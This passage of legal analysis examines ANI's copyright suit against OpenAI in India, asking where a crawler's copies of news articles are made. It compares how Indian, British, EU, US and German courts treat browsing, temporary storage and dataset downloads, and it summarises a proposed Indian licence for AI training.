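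The output claim is factually weak for now because Bansal found that the answers did not substantially reproduce ANI's reports. He also noted that ANI had not pleaded infringement through answers that ChatGPT writes after retrieving web pages, although counsel discussed it at the hearings. He nevertheless concluded provisionally that such answers do not infringe. ANI would need better examples, and probably an amended pleading, to strengthen this claim at trial.

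### The proposed licence for AI training

Parliament could make payment for training depend less on where the training happens. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, set up a committee on AI. The committee published a working paper that December. According to Singh's summary, the paper proposes a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties to a single non-profit body, at rates set by a government-appointed committee.

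Singh's summary gives no rule for models trained abroad. Under the proposal it describes, developers would have to pay when they commercialise their systems, and they would also owe royalties on commercially successful systems already trained on copyrighted works. Sales of a chatbot to Indian users take place in India wherever the company trained it, so a charge on sales could avoid the dispute over access.

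Whether it would do so depends on how Parliament wrote the law. If the royalty is a payment for permission to copy, a company whose copying needs no permission under Indian law could refuse to pay, and OpenAI's territorial argument would be as useful as it is now. If the law instead imposed a separate duty on anyone selling a system in India that was trained on protected works, the place of training would not matter. Singh describes both a licence and a "statutory remuneration right" for owners, which is consistent with either design.

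Access also has a different legal role in the proposal than in Bansal's judgment. Lawful access would be a condition of the licence, so a developer that obtained works unlawfully could fall outside it. No one would need to use access to show where the training took place.

Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* presents the July judgment as differing with the government's paper. They do differ on whether developers should pay, but they share a concern about the practicality of licensing. Bansal thought that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources. The committee considered voluntary licensing unworkable at scale, so it proposed a single place for developers to pay.

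The working paper does not change the law that governs ANI's suit. The government took comments on it until 6 February 2026. If Parliament adopted the retroactive royalty and applied it to models trained abroad, ANI could register its works and collect payment even if it lost on both territorial scope and fair dealing.

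## Is access one of the acts that Indian copyright law reserves to the owner?

Access is not a reserved act, because the Copyright Act gives the owner of a news article no right to decide who may read, view or receive it. OpenAI is therefore right that access alone does not infringe copyright. But a crawler usually does more than access a page. Storing the article electronically is a reserved act, and a computer can hardly receive a web page without storing it for at least a moment.

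### The acts on the list

In India Code's *The Copyright Act, 1957* (1957), the government's official online text, section 14(a) gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to do or authorise these acts:

- reproduce the work in any material form, including by storing it electronically;
- issue copies to the public, other than copies already in circulation;
- perform the work in public or communicate it to the public;
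- make a film or sound recording of it;
- translate it;
- adapt it;
- do any of the above with a translation or adaptation.

These rights cover the whole work and any substantial part of it. OpenAI did not dispute that ANI's articles are literary works.

Someone who reads an ANI report at a newspaper stall does none of the acts reserved to the copyright owner. Silent reading needs no exception, unlike reading extracts aloud in public, which Section 52 exempts because a public reading is a performance.

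Under section 51, a person infringes by doing any of the owner's exclusive acts without a licence. The section also lists ways to infringe without copying anything, such as selling infringing copies, distributing them in the course of trade or importing them into India. Reading an infringing copy is not on that list either, and neither is sending a copy out of India, although Bansal included transmission abroad in his chain of events. In any case, the page that ANI's website sends to a visitor comes from ANI and is not an infringing copy.

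Section 16 makes the list exhaustive by providing that nobody has copyright "or any similar right" in a work except under the Act or another law in force. An April 2026 post on SpicyIP cited this section against ANI's complaint that ChatGPT's search function takes visitors away from its website. Copyright does not guarantee a publisher readers, so lost traffic does not establish infringement. Other rules, such as those against breaking technical locks, can still make some ways of obtaining a work unlawful.

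OpenAI made a point similar to Bansal's when it argued that section 14 contains no exclusive right to "use" a work. This is correct and a good answer to any complaint that a model has learned from ANI's reports. It does not answer the complaint about storage, because OpenAI has to store the reports before training on them.

### Communication to the public is the publisher's act

Communication to the public is the right that sounds most like a right over access. Section 2(ff) defines it as making a work "available for being seen or heard or otherwise enjoyed by the public", by any means other than issuing physical copies. The definition applies whether or not anyone looks at the work. It also covers works that people can open when and where they choose, as on a website.

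If ANI posts an article at 9 a.m. and the first reader opens it at noon, ANI has been communicating it to the public since 9 a.m. The reader is a member of that public and does not communicate anything by opening the page.

The same is true of a crawler, because the publisher is still the one who made the article available. If another website posts the article without a licence, that website's operator infringes, but a visitor who opens the page does not communicate the article to anyone.

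OpenAI also does not communicate an article to the public by passing it from a crawler to its own closed storage. It would if it published its collection for others to download. ChatGPT's answers do reach the public, so Bansal tested the output claim against the right of communication to the public as well as the right of reproduction.

### How electronic storage became reproduction

The original Act of 1957 gave the owner the right to reproduce a literary work "in any material form". In 1994, Parliament added the words "including the storing of it in any medium by electronic means", and the change took effect in May 1995.

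In paragraphs 145 to 149, Bansal reads these words broadly. He notes that section 14 does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage, and that under section 51 the purpose of the storage is irrelevant to infringement. On this reading, a company reproduces an article whether it stores it briefly to extract patterns of grammar or saves it for reprinting.

The temporary storage that OpenAI admits to is therefore enough, and Bansal added in paragraph 169 that deleting the works after training would not change that. OpenAI argued that he should interpret section 14 according to its purpose, because the copies are an intermediate step in training and are not meant for people to read.

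Bansal was right that section 14 contains no minimum period of storage, but section 52 supports his reading more strongly. In 2012, Parliament added exceptions for "transient or incidental storage" to section 52, which would be unnecessary if short-lived storage were never reproduction. The same amending Act extended the storage right to photographs, films and sound recordings, so Parliament was considering the scope of the right when it wrote the exceptions. This does not settle the matter, since legislatures sometimes add an exception only to remove doubt, but it makes his reading the more natural one.

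### Is there a separate right of storage?

Scaria and Flux Labs, the start-up that intervened on OpenAI's side, argued that storage alone does not infringe. Section 14 places the word "storing" within the right of reproduction, so Scaria argued that the owner has no separate right of storage and that storing a work without reproducing it does not infringe.

His reading of the grammar is sound, because "including" makes storage a form of reproduction. But it does not help OpenAI much, since saving a web page creates a new copy. The distinction would matter to someone who only keeps an existing copy, such as a company that buys a hard drive full of articles and stores it without copying them.

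The argument helps OpenAI only if reproduction means something narrower than making a copy. Scaria came close to such a definition when he described training as "non-expressive use", meaning that the developer extracts patterns and correlations from the text and does not use it for what the author expressed. If reproduction requires some use of the author's expression, a copy that only a machine processes might not count as reproduction.

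Flux Labs argued that the purpose of copyright is to prevent the circulation of a work in public. On that view, storage would infringe only as part of a reproduction that serves such circulation.

Bansal did not address either argument by name, but he rejected both in substance in paragraphs 148 and 149. He held that electronic storage amounts to reproduction, whatever its purpose. The digital news publishers had similarly argued that the words "any medium" and "any material form" rule out any requirement that people be able to perceive the copy.

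The Flux Labs argument fits the Act poorly. Section 14 lists issuing copies to the public and communicating a work to the public separately from reproduction. If reproduction also required circulation, the reproduction right would add little, and the fair dealing exception for private use would be largely unnecessary.

Scaria's concern is harder to dismiss. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and rules of grammar free for everyone. If a developer can extract these only by copying the article, a strict rule on copying gives the owner some control over them. But a court can take this into account under fair dealing, where the purpose of the copying is relevant, without holding that no copying took place.

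### Why a machine's access usually involves copying

Suppose the reader at the newspaper stall opens the same report on a phone. Even if the reader only looks at the report, the phone has to hold a copy in memory, at least briefly, to display the text. In the terms of paragraph 149, this is temporary storage by electronic means.

A crawler also receives a page by making a copy of it, even before it saves anything for training. A lawyer can consider the request and receipt of a page separately from the copying, but a crawler rarely accesses a page without copying it.

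This gives ANI a possible reply to OpenAI's November filing, provided that the machine making the copy was in India.

The reply also depends on how much of the work the machine holds. Section 14 covers only a work or a substantial part of it, so a machine that processed a long text in tiny fragments, discarding each before the next arrived, might never hold enough. That is unlikely with news reports, which are short enough for a crawler to hold in full.

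It is also somewhat unclear whether Bansal meant to include copies that last only a fraction of a second. His words are wide enough to cover them, but he was deciding about copies that OpenAI keeps for use in training and did not have to consider such brief ones. A later court could treat brief copies differently and still agree with him that storage for training is reproduction.

Taken literally, his reading means that everyone who opens a news site reproduces the articles on it. Courts in other countries have faced the same problem. In India, an ordinary reader could rely on the fair dealing exception for personal use, because the explanation to that exception expressly protects electronic storage for such use. The reader could also argue that a publisher who puts an article on the open web permits the copies needed to read it.

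The argument from permission would be harder for a crawler's operator to make, because permission to read an article does not obviously include permission to collect it for training. OpenAI accepts that copyright still protects articles that anyone can read for free. It relied on fair dealing for the copies it keeps, but two narrower exceptions might cover the intermediate copies a crawler makes.

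### Can a crawler use the exceptions for short-lived copies?

Section 52(1)(b) excuses transient or incidental storage "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public". The clearest example is the copy that network equipment makes while passing a page from a server to a reader. The exception applies regardless of what the person responsible knows or whether the owner objects. Its wording is not limited to network operators, so a reader could argue that it also covers the copy a browser needs to receive a page.

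OpenAI could make the same argument about the copy in a crawler's working memory while a page arrives. ANI could answer that the crawler receives the page only to save it, so the storage is not "purely" part of transmission. The wording seems to favour OpenAI slightly, because it refers to the process in which the storage occurs, not to what the recipient plans to do next. But a court could reasonably treat receiving and saving the page as a single act of collection.

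Clause (b) does not cover the page once the crawler has saved it for later use, because the transmission is over by then. Ramanujan and the music industry both argued that the copies used in training are neither transient nor incidental. Broadband India Forum, a think tank supporting OpenAI, called the storage incidental because the models do not keep the works. But the clause requires storage within the process of transmission or communication, so storage that is merely incidental to training does not qualify. Deleting a copy later does not make it transient if OpenAI has kept it throughout the training.

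Bansal did not have to decide this point because OpenAI based its defence on fair dealing.

Section 52(1)(c) covers transient or incidental storage for the purpose of "providing electronic links, access or integration". It does not apply if the owner has expressly prohibited the links, access or integration, or if the person responsible knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the stored copy is infringing.

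A search engine that briefly stores pages to link to them could use this exception. A crawler that collects training data could not easily use it, because the crawler gives nobody a link or access to the articles. The finding that OpenAI keeps its training data closed to the public helped the company on fair dealing, but would count against it here.

A developer might argue that training "integrates" the articles into a model. The Act does not define the word, but alongside "links" and "access" it more naturally describes bringing online content together for users. The exception fits ChatGPT's search function better than it fits training, since OpenAI says the search function gives users links to its sources.

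The complaint procedure attached to clause (c) also suggests that Parliament had online services in mind. An owner can complain in writing about the storage, according to *Exceptions To Infringement Under Copyright Act, 1957*, a page from DPIIT, the government department responsible for copyright. The person responsible for the storage must then stop facilitating access for 21 days, or until a court order arrives within that time. If no order arrives, access may resume. This procedure suits a search engine or a video platform, but a developer with a private training collection has no public access to suspend.

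Of these provisions, clause (c) comes closest to giving an owner control over access, because the owner can remove the clause's protection by expressly prohibiting access. But the prohibition does not make access a restricted act. It only removes an exception for storage, and a person who has stored nothing does not need that exception.

The department's page calls everything in section 52 an exception. In paragraphs 150 and 151, Bansal goes further and treats section 52 as a limit on the owner's rights themselves, because section 14 grants those rights "subject to the provisions of this Act". On his reading, the owner has no right over an act that satisfies a clause of section 52.

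If clause (b) covers the copy a crawler makes when it receives an article, that copy does not infringe, just as reading the article on paper does not, and ANI cannot rely on it as a restricted act in India.

### Access as evidence of copying

In copyright cases, lawyers also use "access" to mean the opportunity to copy. Someone who writes something similar to an earlier work without copying it does not infringe, so a claimant must show that the defendant took the material from the claimant's work. Since there is seldom a witness to the copying, claimants usually rely on similarities between the works and on evidence that the defendant had seen the original.

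The Supreme Court's leading case on infringement, *R.G. Anand v. Delux Films* (1978), shows the limits of such evidence. Anand, a playwright, had read his play to a film director, who then made a film that also dealt with prejudice between people from different Indian provinces. The director undoubtedly knew the play, but Anand lost because the film developed the theme differently.

Bansal quotes the seven propositions in which the Supreme Court summarised the law. They focus on whether the defendant copied the author's expression, and they require "clear and cogent evidence" of copying. None of them makes it infringement to have had an opportunity to see the work.

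Lack of access can also weaken a claim. In *Sameer Wadekar v. Netflix* (2020), the Bombay High Court refused to stop the release of the horror series *Betaal*. A writer said the series copied his story, but he had not shown how the story reached the makers of the series.

In ANI's case, this kind of evidence matters little to whether OpenAI stored ANI's works at all, because OpenAI admits that it did. It matters more for individual articles, since ANI has not identified any that OpenAI used in training. A server log showing that OpenAI's crawler fetched a particular article before a model's cut-off date would be useful evidence that OpenAI had copied it.

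Bansal's reasoning on the output claim already relied partly on access in this sense, although Bansal did not use the word. ANI's sample articles were published after the models were trained, so the models had no opportunity to memorise them.

A log entry of this kind would help prove that OpenAI copied an article, but it would not make the fetching itself an infringement. The entry would be equally good evidence of copying whether the crawler ran in Mumbai or Virginia.

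## Where are copies made when a crawler fetches a page from an Indian website?

When a crawler fetches a page, the first copy outside the publisher's control is normally made on the crawler's own machine. Fetching a page from an Indian website therefore creates that copy in India if the machine is in Mumbai, but not if it is in Virginia.

### From ANI's newsroom to the crawler

Suppose ANI posted a 600-word report on a state election in March 2022, a month before the cut-off for GPT-4's training data, and a crawler collected it for OpenAI. The example has to be invented because ANI has not identified a real article that OpenAI used in training.

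ANI publishes the report by saving a copy on a web server, a computer that answers requests for pages. Engineers call this the origin server because the official version of the page comes from it. ANI may own the server or rent space on it from a hosting company. Either way, ANI makes or authorises the copy, so the copy does not infringe copyright. The copy's location depends on ANI's hosting arrangements.

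Next, the operator's crawler, running on a machine in a data centre, finds the report's address by following a link and sends a request for it. The request follows HTTP, the standard browsers and websites use to exchange pages. It contains the page's address and usually a label identifying the program. In its documentation for website owners, OpenAI calls the crawler that collects training material GPTBot. The request contains none of the report's text, so nobody has copied the report yet.

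The origin server then reads the page into memory and sends it out in small packets. Network equipment in India and along the route holds each packet for a fraction of a second before passing it on. News sites normally encrypt this traffic, so a telecom company in Mumbai that carries it doesn't hold a readable copy of the article. If a court treated the encrypted packets as copies, the exception for storage during transmission would very likely cover them.

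Many publishers use a content delivery network, a company whose servers in many cities keep copies of the publisher's pages and answer requests for them. The publisher can use HTTP to set how long a copy stays valid. The network usually answers from a server near the machine that sent the request, so a crawler in Virginia would probably receive the page from an American server. If that server has a valid copy, it does not need to contact the publisher's server in India. Otherwise it fetches the page from there, usually keeps a copy, and passes the page on. The network does this on the publisher's behalf, so the publisher has authorised these copies too.

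The crawler's machine decrypts the packets and reassembles the page in its working memory, which completes the access. The reassembled page is the first complete copy made by someone not working for ANI, and it is made in the country where the crawler runs.

### From the crawler to the model

If the operator wants to keep the page, the crawler writes it to disk or sends it to a storage system, which may be in another country. Saving the page in this way turns access into scraping. OpenAI's undisputed account is that the training data ends up on servers in the United States, but this doesn't establish where the crawler first saved the page. A crawler can save thousands of pages locally and then send them on in a batch, in which case the first lasting copy is made where the crawler is.

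The developer then filters the collection. One program strips out menus and advertisements, and others score each document for quality and remove harmful material. ANI argued that OpenAI cannot filter articles without storing them. ANI is correct in that a program must hold a text to score it, though the program may hold it only in memory.

Developers commonly remove duplicates as well, a step that Bansal did not describe. This matters for a news agency because the election report may appear on ANI's own site and on dozens of subscribers' sites. If the developer keeps only one version, it may have come from a subscriber's server rather than ANI's, even though the text is ANI's.

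Next, in tokenisation, a program converts the article into a list of numbers and saves it. The same program can normally turn the numbers back into the original wording, so the new file still contains the article in another notation. Whether that file is a further reproduction is disputed, and Ramanujan, one of the amici, wanted the question left for trial. The answer has little bearing on where the copying happened because, according to OpenAI, the text is already on American servers by the time it is tokenised.

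During training, OpenAI's machines repeatedly load the numbers into the memory of many processors. Each round creates more short-lived copies, also in the United States.

Once the page arrives, OpenAI or its supplier makes at least five kinds of copy: in the crawler's memory, on disk, as filtered text, as numbers, and in the processors' memory. If OpenAI's account of its servers is right, only the copy in the crawler's memory and the first copy saved to disk could be in India.

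### Five ways to collect the same report

The report could reach OpenAI's storage by several routes. The table covers the case where ANI's origin server is in India and OpenAI ends up storing the text in the United States. Its fourth column leaves out copies made by ANI, the companies that host its pages and its licensed subscribers.

| Route | Does the page come from a server in India? | Is the requesting machine in India? | Where does the first stored copy arise? | Does anyone other than ANI or its host make a copy in India? |
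|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler abroad, ANI's server in India | Yes | No | Abroad, on the crawler's machine | No |
| Crawler abroad, delivery-network copy abroad | No | No | Abroad, on the crawler's machine | No |
| Text from a Common Crawl archive | No, from the archive | No | Where Common Crawl's crawler runs | Only if that crawler ran in India |
| Text from a foreign subscriber's website | No | No | Abroad, on the crawler's machine | No |
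| Crawler in India | Yes | Yes | India, on the crawler's machine | Yes |

Four of the five routes normally involve no copying in India by an outsider. Only a crawler in India certainly does.

On the Common Crawl route, a non-profit called Common Crawl collects the page for an archive of web pages that it publishes for anyone to analyse. It requests the report from ANI's site and stores the copy it receives in an Amazon data-centre region in Northern Virginia. It also offers files of plain text that it has extracted from the pages. OpenAI's part begins later, when it copies the text from the archive.

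Even that download need not come from Virginia. Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide recommends working in the region where the data is stored, but it also points users to a second store run by the AI platform Hugging Face, whose delivery network holds copies in several regions. An ANI report could pass through machines run by three or four organisations before a developer uses it, and none of those machines has to be in India. It is unclear where Common Crawl's own crawler ran. The *CCBot* page explains how to recognise the crawler by its network address but doesn't name a country.

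In the subscriber route, ANI lawfully sends the report from India to a licensed customer abroad. A newspaper in Dubai, for example, might receive the election report through ANI's subscription feed and post it on a server there. A crawler in the United States could then fetch it from that server.

ANI relies on this spread of its reports, telling the court that a model is more likely to repeat a text that appears on many sites. That may help ANI show memorisation, but it makes the territorial argument harder, because the more sites carry a report, the less reason there is to assume that OpenAI copied it from ANI's own server. If a subscriber is Indian and hosts its website in India, the page still comes from India, but from the subscriber's server.

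If OpenAI or its supplier ran the crawler on a rented machine in India, for example in Mumbai, it would receive the report there and then send it to the United States. It would have copied the report in India, and ANI could base a claim on that copy without arguing that access brings a foreign copy under Indian law. The exception for copies made during transmission might excuse a copy held only in memory, but probably not one saved to disk. ANI would still need Bansal's chain of events, or some other argument, to bring the later copies in the United States under the Act.

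### The two meanings of "access from India"

"Access from India" can mean either that the machine requesting the page is in India or that the page itself is.

A crawler in Virginia that fetches a page from a server in Mumbai accesses it from India only in the sense that the page came from there. The crawler makes its copy in Virginia. If ANI instead rented a server in Singapore and OpenAI ran a crawler in Mumbai, the page would come from Singapore, but the crawler would copy it in India. A court that considered only the page's source would find access from India in the first case but not in the second, where OpenAI made its copy in India.

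Two of the routes fit Bansal's chain of access from India, transmission abroad and storage on American servers. In the first, a crawler abroad fetches the report from ANI's server in India, which causes the page to leave the country, and OpenAI then stores it. The second, a crawler in India, fits better because its operator both receives the page there and sends it abroad.

The delivery-network route is less certain. If the American server already has the report, the page left India earlier, perhaps because a reader in New York opened it. If the server's copy has expired, the crawler's request makes the network fetch the page from India again. The chain's existence could then depend on whether someone else in the United States had read the article ten minutes before, which would be a strange basis for deciding the reach of a statute.

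For text from Common Crawl, the chain exists only if a court treats Common Crawl's request as the start of OpenAI's conduct. ANI might argue that OpenAI knowingly took advantage of the earlier collection. But Common Crawl collects pages for anyone to use, and OpenAI may have downloaded them months or years later. For text from the subscriber in Dubai, the only transmission out of India is ANI's delivery to that subscriber.

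Another drawback of reading "from India" as the source of the page is that the publisher's choice of hosting company would determine whether the test is met. A Kenyan newspaper hosted in Mumbai would meet it, while an Indian newspaper hosted in Singapore would not. Neither result has much to do with whom the Indian Act is meant to protect or whose conduct it is meant to regulate.

A defender of the judgment could avoid this by reading the phrase more loosely, to mean access to an Indian publisher's works wherever its server is. All five routes would then qualify. But the phrase would then describe who owns the works rather than anything that happened in India during the collection, and Bansal accepted that the Act does not by itself apply to foreign copying of an Indian owner's works.

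The location of the requesting machine is the better of the two tests because it depends on something the crawler's operator did and could have done elsewhere. The judgment contains no evidence of access from India in this sense.

When someone in Delhi asks ChatGPT about the news, ChatGPT may visit a website to answer. OpenAI's machine, not the user's phone, sends that request, and the machine could be in any country. OpenAI uses a separate program for these visits, ChatGPT-User, which it says does not crawl the web automatically. The prompts that ANI typed in Delhi therefore show where it received the answers, but not where OpenAI collected its training data.

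### What the court knows about ANI's articles

Paragraphs 15 to 18 of the Delhi High Court's judgment describe how developers collect training data. Bansal based this account on the submissions and on "common general knowledge", and cited a textbook and academic articles. He said that web text usually comes from collections such as Common Crawl, which is a reasonable description of the industry. OpenAI did use a filtered version of Common Crawl for GPT-3, an earlier model it described in 2020. But Bansal made no finding in these paragraphs about how OpenAI obtained any ANI report for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

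In paragraph 200, Bansal recorded that OpenAI obtains its copies from what is freely available on ANI's website. This could mean that OpenAI sends a crawler to the site or that it uses an archive Common Crawl made from the site. Bansal did not need to ask which, because he was dealing with piracy and paywalls.

In paragraph 202 he turned to the articles. ANI's sample reports postdated the training cut-offs, and ANI offered no other examples at the hearing to show that OpenAI had trained on text from its website. He therefore found no factual basis for holding that the training infringed. He continued the analysis only because OpenAI had admitted temporary storage in written submissions, which he lists in a footnote.

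That admission establishes that copying occurred, but not which articles OpenAI copied, who collected them, or where the first copy was made. No passage in the 135 pages gives the location of ANI's servers or OpenAI's crawlers, or states whether ANI used a delivery network. The chain of events in paragraph 51 is therefore an account of how OpenAI might have collected an article, not the history of any particular one.

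Bansal had some excuse for not going further, since he was deciding an interim application and nobody seems to have argued the point. Both amici assumed that OpenAI had accessed data from India. In its November filing, as 凤凰网 reports it, OpenAI disputes only what such access proves. If OpenAI has conceded access from India, it matters which meaning it conceded, because agreeing that a page came from an Indian website concedes much less than agreeing that a crawler ran in India.

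### How ANI could fill the gaps

ANI can prove part of the route from its own records. Its hosting contracts would show where the origin server was in 2022 and 2024, and whether a delivery network answered requests for it. A server log normally records the time of each request, the page, the requesting program's label and its network address. The address is more reliable than the label, which is easy to fake, and Common Crawl warns that other crawlers pretend to be its own. OpenAI publishes its crawlers' addresses, and large cloud companies publish which of their addresses belong to which region, so ANI can often trace a logged request to a particular part of the world.

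ANI could also mistake the purpose of a visit if it relied on the label alone. OpenAI has a separate crawler for ChatGPT's search function, but says it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a website allows both. A visit by the search crawler could therefore be relevant to the training claim. A visit by ChatGPT-User would more likely result from someone's question, possibly one of ANI's own test prompts.

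Logs may be of little use for the older model, GPT-4. OpenAI first announced GPTBot in August 2023, sixteen months after GPT-4's training cut-off, so a log from early 2022 would not contain that name. ANI may no longer have logs from that time, and if a delivery network answered the requests, its records would matter more than ANI's.

ANI could also check the index that Common Crawl publishes for each release of its archive to see whether its articles appear and when Common Crawl captured them. This would give ANI its first list of real articles from before the cut-offs. It would not prove that OpenAI trained on them, because OpenAI may have used other releases or filtered the articles out.

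OpenAI holds the most useful evidence. In commercial suits, the Code of Civil Procedure requires both sides to disclose relevant documents and, with the court's permission, lets each send the other written questions. ANI could ask which data centres OpenAI's crawlers used, where they first saved the pages, and how much of the text came from Common Crawl. Indian evidence law also requires a party with special knowledge of a fact to prove it. Courts apply that rule cautiously, however, and still expect the claimant to make out a basic case.

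The evidence needed to answer this question may well still exist, because OpenAI says that American law requires it to preserve the training data. If the preserved files include each document's web address, a search could show which ANI reports OpenAI holds and whether they came from ANI's site or a subscriber's. ANI would need the crawling records to find out where the crawler was, because the web addresses would not show this. If those records showed that every crawler was outside India, the only step that took place in India would be ANI's own server sending the page.

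## Do courts elsewhere treat viewing, downloading and training as separate acts?

Courts in Britain, the European Union and the United States distinguish reading a work from copying it. In recent AI cases, they have also distinguished copying works to build a training dataset from copying them during training. They disagree about whether the purpose of the later copying can excuse the earlier copying. This reasoning concerns whether an act is lawful, not which country's law applies, so it bears only indirectly on the Delhi judge's refusal to split the chain of events into separate acts.

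### Viewing a web page

The leading case on browsing concerned a news-monitoring service called Meltwater. Its software indexed the words on newspapers' websites, and its customers received reports containing headlines, opening words and a few words around each search term. The Newspaper Licensing Agency, which British newspaper publishers had set up to sell licences, wanted both Meltwater and its customers to have one. Meltwater agreed to take a licence, but an association of public relations firms argued that its members did not need one just to read the reports on Meltwater's website.

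In *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013), Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court said that reading a pirated printed book does not infringe copyright, although selling one may. Reading online is more complicated because the computer copies the page onto the screen and into its cache, a temporary store on the hard disk that makes browsing faster. Two lower courts had held that readers needed a licence for these copies, partly because a reader chooses to open the page.

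The Supreme Court disagreed. It relied on Article 5(1) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which was then part of British law. The article excuses certain temporary copies whose only purpose is to enable transmission by an intermediary or a "lawful use" of the work. A use can be lawful without the owner's permission if copyright law does not restrict it. Copyright law does not restrict reading, so Article 5(1) excuses the temporary copies a computer must make to display a page.

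Sumption relied heavily on an earlier EU case about Karen Murphy, who used a Greek satellite decoder to show football in her British pub. The EU Court of Justice held that merely receiving the broadcast was not a restricted act, and that Article 5(1) excused the copies in the decoder's memory and on the screen. It also held that Murphy had infringed the separate right of communication to the public, but that did not make the reception unlawful.

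While the EU was drafting the directive, an advisory committee suggested giving owners more control by prohibiting any unauthorised copy that "in effect is consumption of the work". The EU did not adopt the suggestion.

The Supreme Court asked the EU court to confirm its view of browsing, since the answer would affect millions of people across Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed it in *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014), with slightly different reasoning. Sumption had called both the screen copies and the cached copies transient. The EU judges used that word only for the screen copies, which disappear when the reader leaves the page, and called the cached copies "incidental" because they have no purpose apart from browsing.

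The EU judges also held that the website's publisher makes the work available to the public and must have the owner's permission, and that the visitor only takes advantage of that communication. The case-law site IPPT reproduces these passages in *On-screen and cached copies when viewing a website* (2014). The Indian Act divides the roles in the same way, since ANI communicates a report to the public by posting it.

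OpenAI could cite these rulings to show that access alone does not infringe copyright, but its position is closer to Meltwater's than to that of Meltwater's customers. Both companies run software that collects text from news websites to build a product. Sumption stressed that the exception for browsing did not affect Meltwater's duty to obtain a licence for uploading protected material or making lasting copies. He thought Meltwater's fee would probably rise if its customers no longer needed licences. Because Meltwater had already agreed to pay, the court did not have to decide whether indexing the newspapers infringed copyright.

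### When does a temporary copy become a lasting one?

The conditions for the European exception come from two rulings, in 2009 and 2012, about the Danish media-monitoring company Infopaq. Infopaq scanned newspaper articles, converted the scans into text, extracted each search term with the five words on either side, and printed the extracts. The EU court listed five conditions that each copy had to meet:

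1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its sole purpose is to enable transmission by an intermediary or a lawful use.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

The scan, the text file and the file of extracts could all qualify if the software deleted them automatically once it had finished using them, but the printout could not, because it lasted until someone decided to throw it away. Sumption described this as the difference between using a computer to view a work and using it to record one.

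A page in a crawler's working memory could pass this test if the software discards it automatically. A page saved to disk for training would fail if OpenAI decides when to delete it, even if that is at the end of a training run.

The Infopaq rulings partly support AI developers, because they show that the exception can cover automated text extraction as well as reading by a person. But the court also said that a copyist gains a separate economic advantage if it is likely to profit from exploiting the temporary copies themselves. A developer that reuses a collection to train one commercial model after another seems to gain such an advantage.

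The Indian exception for storage during transmission, section 52(1)(b), is narrower than the European one, Article 5(1), because it does not mention other lawful uses. In the British case, the Newspaper Licensing Agency argued that Article 5(1) applied only to copies made within the network. Lord Sumption called this an "impossible contention", partly because the provision mentions lawful uses separately from transmission.

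ANI could make the same argument about section 52(1)(b) with a better chance of success, so a Delhi court could not rely on the British ruling alone to excuse the copy in a crawler's memory.

### Copies in memory under American law

American courts can find that a very brief reproduction does not count as a copy, so it needs no exception. The US Copyright Act requires a copy to be "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work "for a period of more than transitory duration".

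In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western United States applied this definition to computer repairs. Peak's technicians switched on their customers' computers, which loaded MAI's operating system into memory. The court held that loading the program made a copy, because it stayed in memory long enough for a technician to use it and read its error log. Congress created an exception for computer maintenance in 1998 but did not change the definition of a copy.

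*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) concerned much shorter storage. A cable company planned to record television programmes on its own servers for customers to watch later. The programmes passed through a buffer, which held each piece of data for no more than 1.2 seconds before overwriting it. The federal appeals court in New York decided that this was too short to make a copy. It read *MAI* as a case in which nobody had raised the issue of duration.

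If a crawler held a news page in memory for a fraction of a second before discarding it, a court in New York might find that it had made no copy. Under Bansal's reading of the Indian Act, which has no minimum storage period, the crawler would have reproduced the page. EU law is closer to that reading, because the directive's reproduction right expressly covers "temporary or permanent" copies. The same crawler could therefore need a copyright exception in Delhi or Hamburg but not in New York.

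A US appeals court has also protected readers. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that even if the copies browsers automatically save in their caches could infringe copyright, making them was fair use in that case.

### Downloading a picture to build a dataset

Two Hamburg courts have considered the downloading of works to build a dataset, a step between viewing a work and training a model on it. The German non-profit LAION created a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains that the dataset contains links to the images, but LAION had to download the images to make it. LAION's software checked that each image matched its description by comparing the two. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded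 one of his images from a stock agency's website.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. It distinguished between making the dataset, training a model on it and using the model to create new images, and ruled only on the copying for the dataset. It declined to judge the download by how other people might later use models trained on the dataset to generate content, because nobody could reliably foresee those uses when LAION made the copy.

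LAION first relied on the German version of the exception for temporary copies, saying it had downloaded the picture only to analyse it. The court answered that the download was neither transient nor incidental, because LAION had deliberately obtained the picture before analysing it. It also did not accept that automatic deletion made the copy transient, since LAION had programmed its software to delete the files.

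The Hamburg court's reasoning helps ANI answer any argument that a crawler's copies are merely a technical part of training. A developer that downloads a page to analyse it makes a copy that a court can assess separately, even if the developer soon deletes it. The reasoning is less useful for connecting the download with later training, because the court treated the two separately.

LAION nevertheless won under an exception for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse works for patterns and other information. German law has one such exception for scientific research and another that businesses can also use. The Regional Court relied on the research exception. On 10 December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the appeal judges relied on both exceptions. The court allowed a further appeal, which Hogan Lovells,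 another law firm, listed in 2026 as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* describes the disputed act as downloading an image to analyse it and compare it with a text description, so its title makes the ruling sound broader than it was. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) had already pointed out that the case was not about training a model or generating content. A developer that trains on the pictures in LAION's dataset has to download them from the links, and would need its own legal basis for doing so.

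The mining exception for businesses also treats access and copying as separate acts. It permits copying only of works that are lawfully accessible. The Indian government's proposed licence for AI training would set the same condition.

### Training as a further stage

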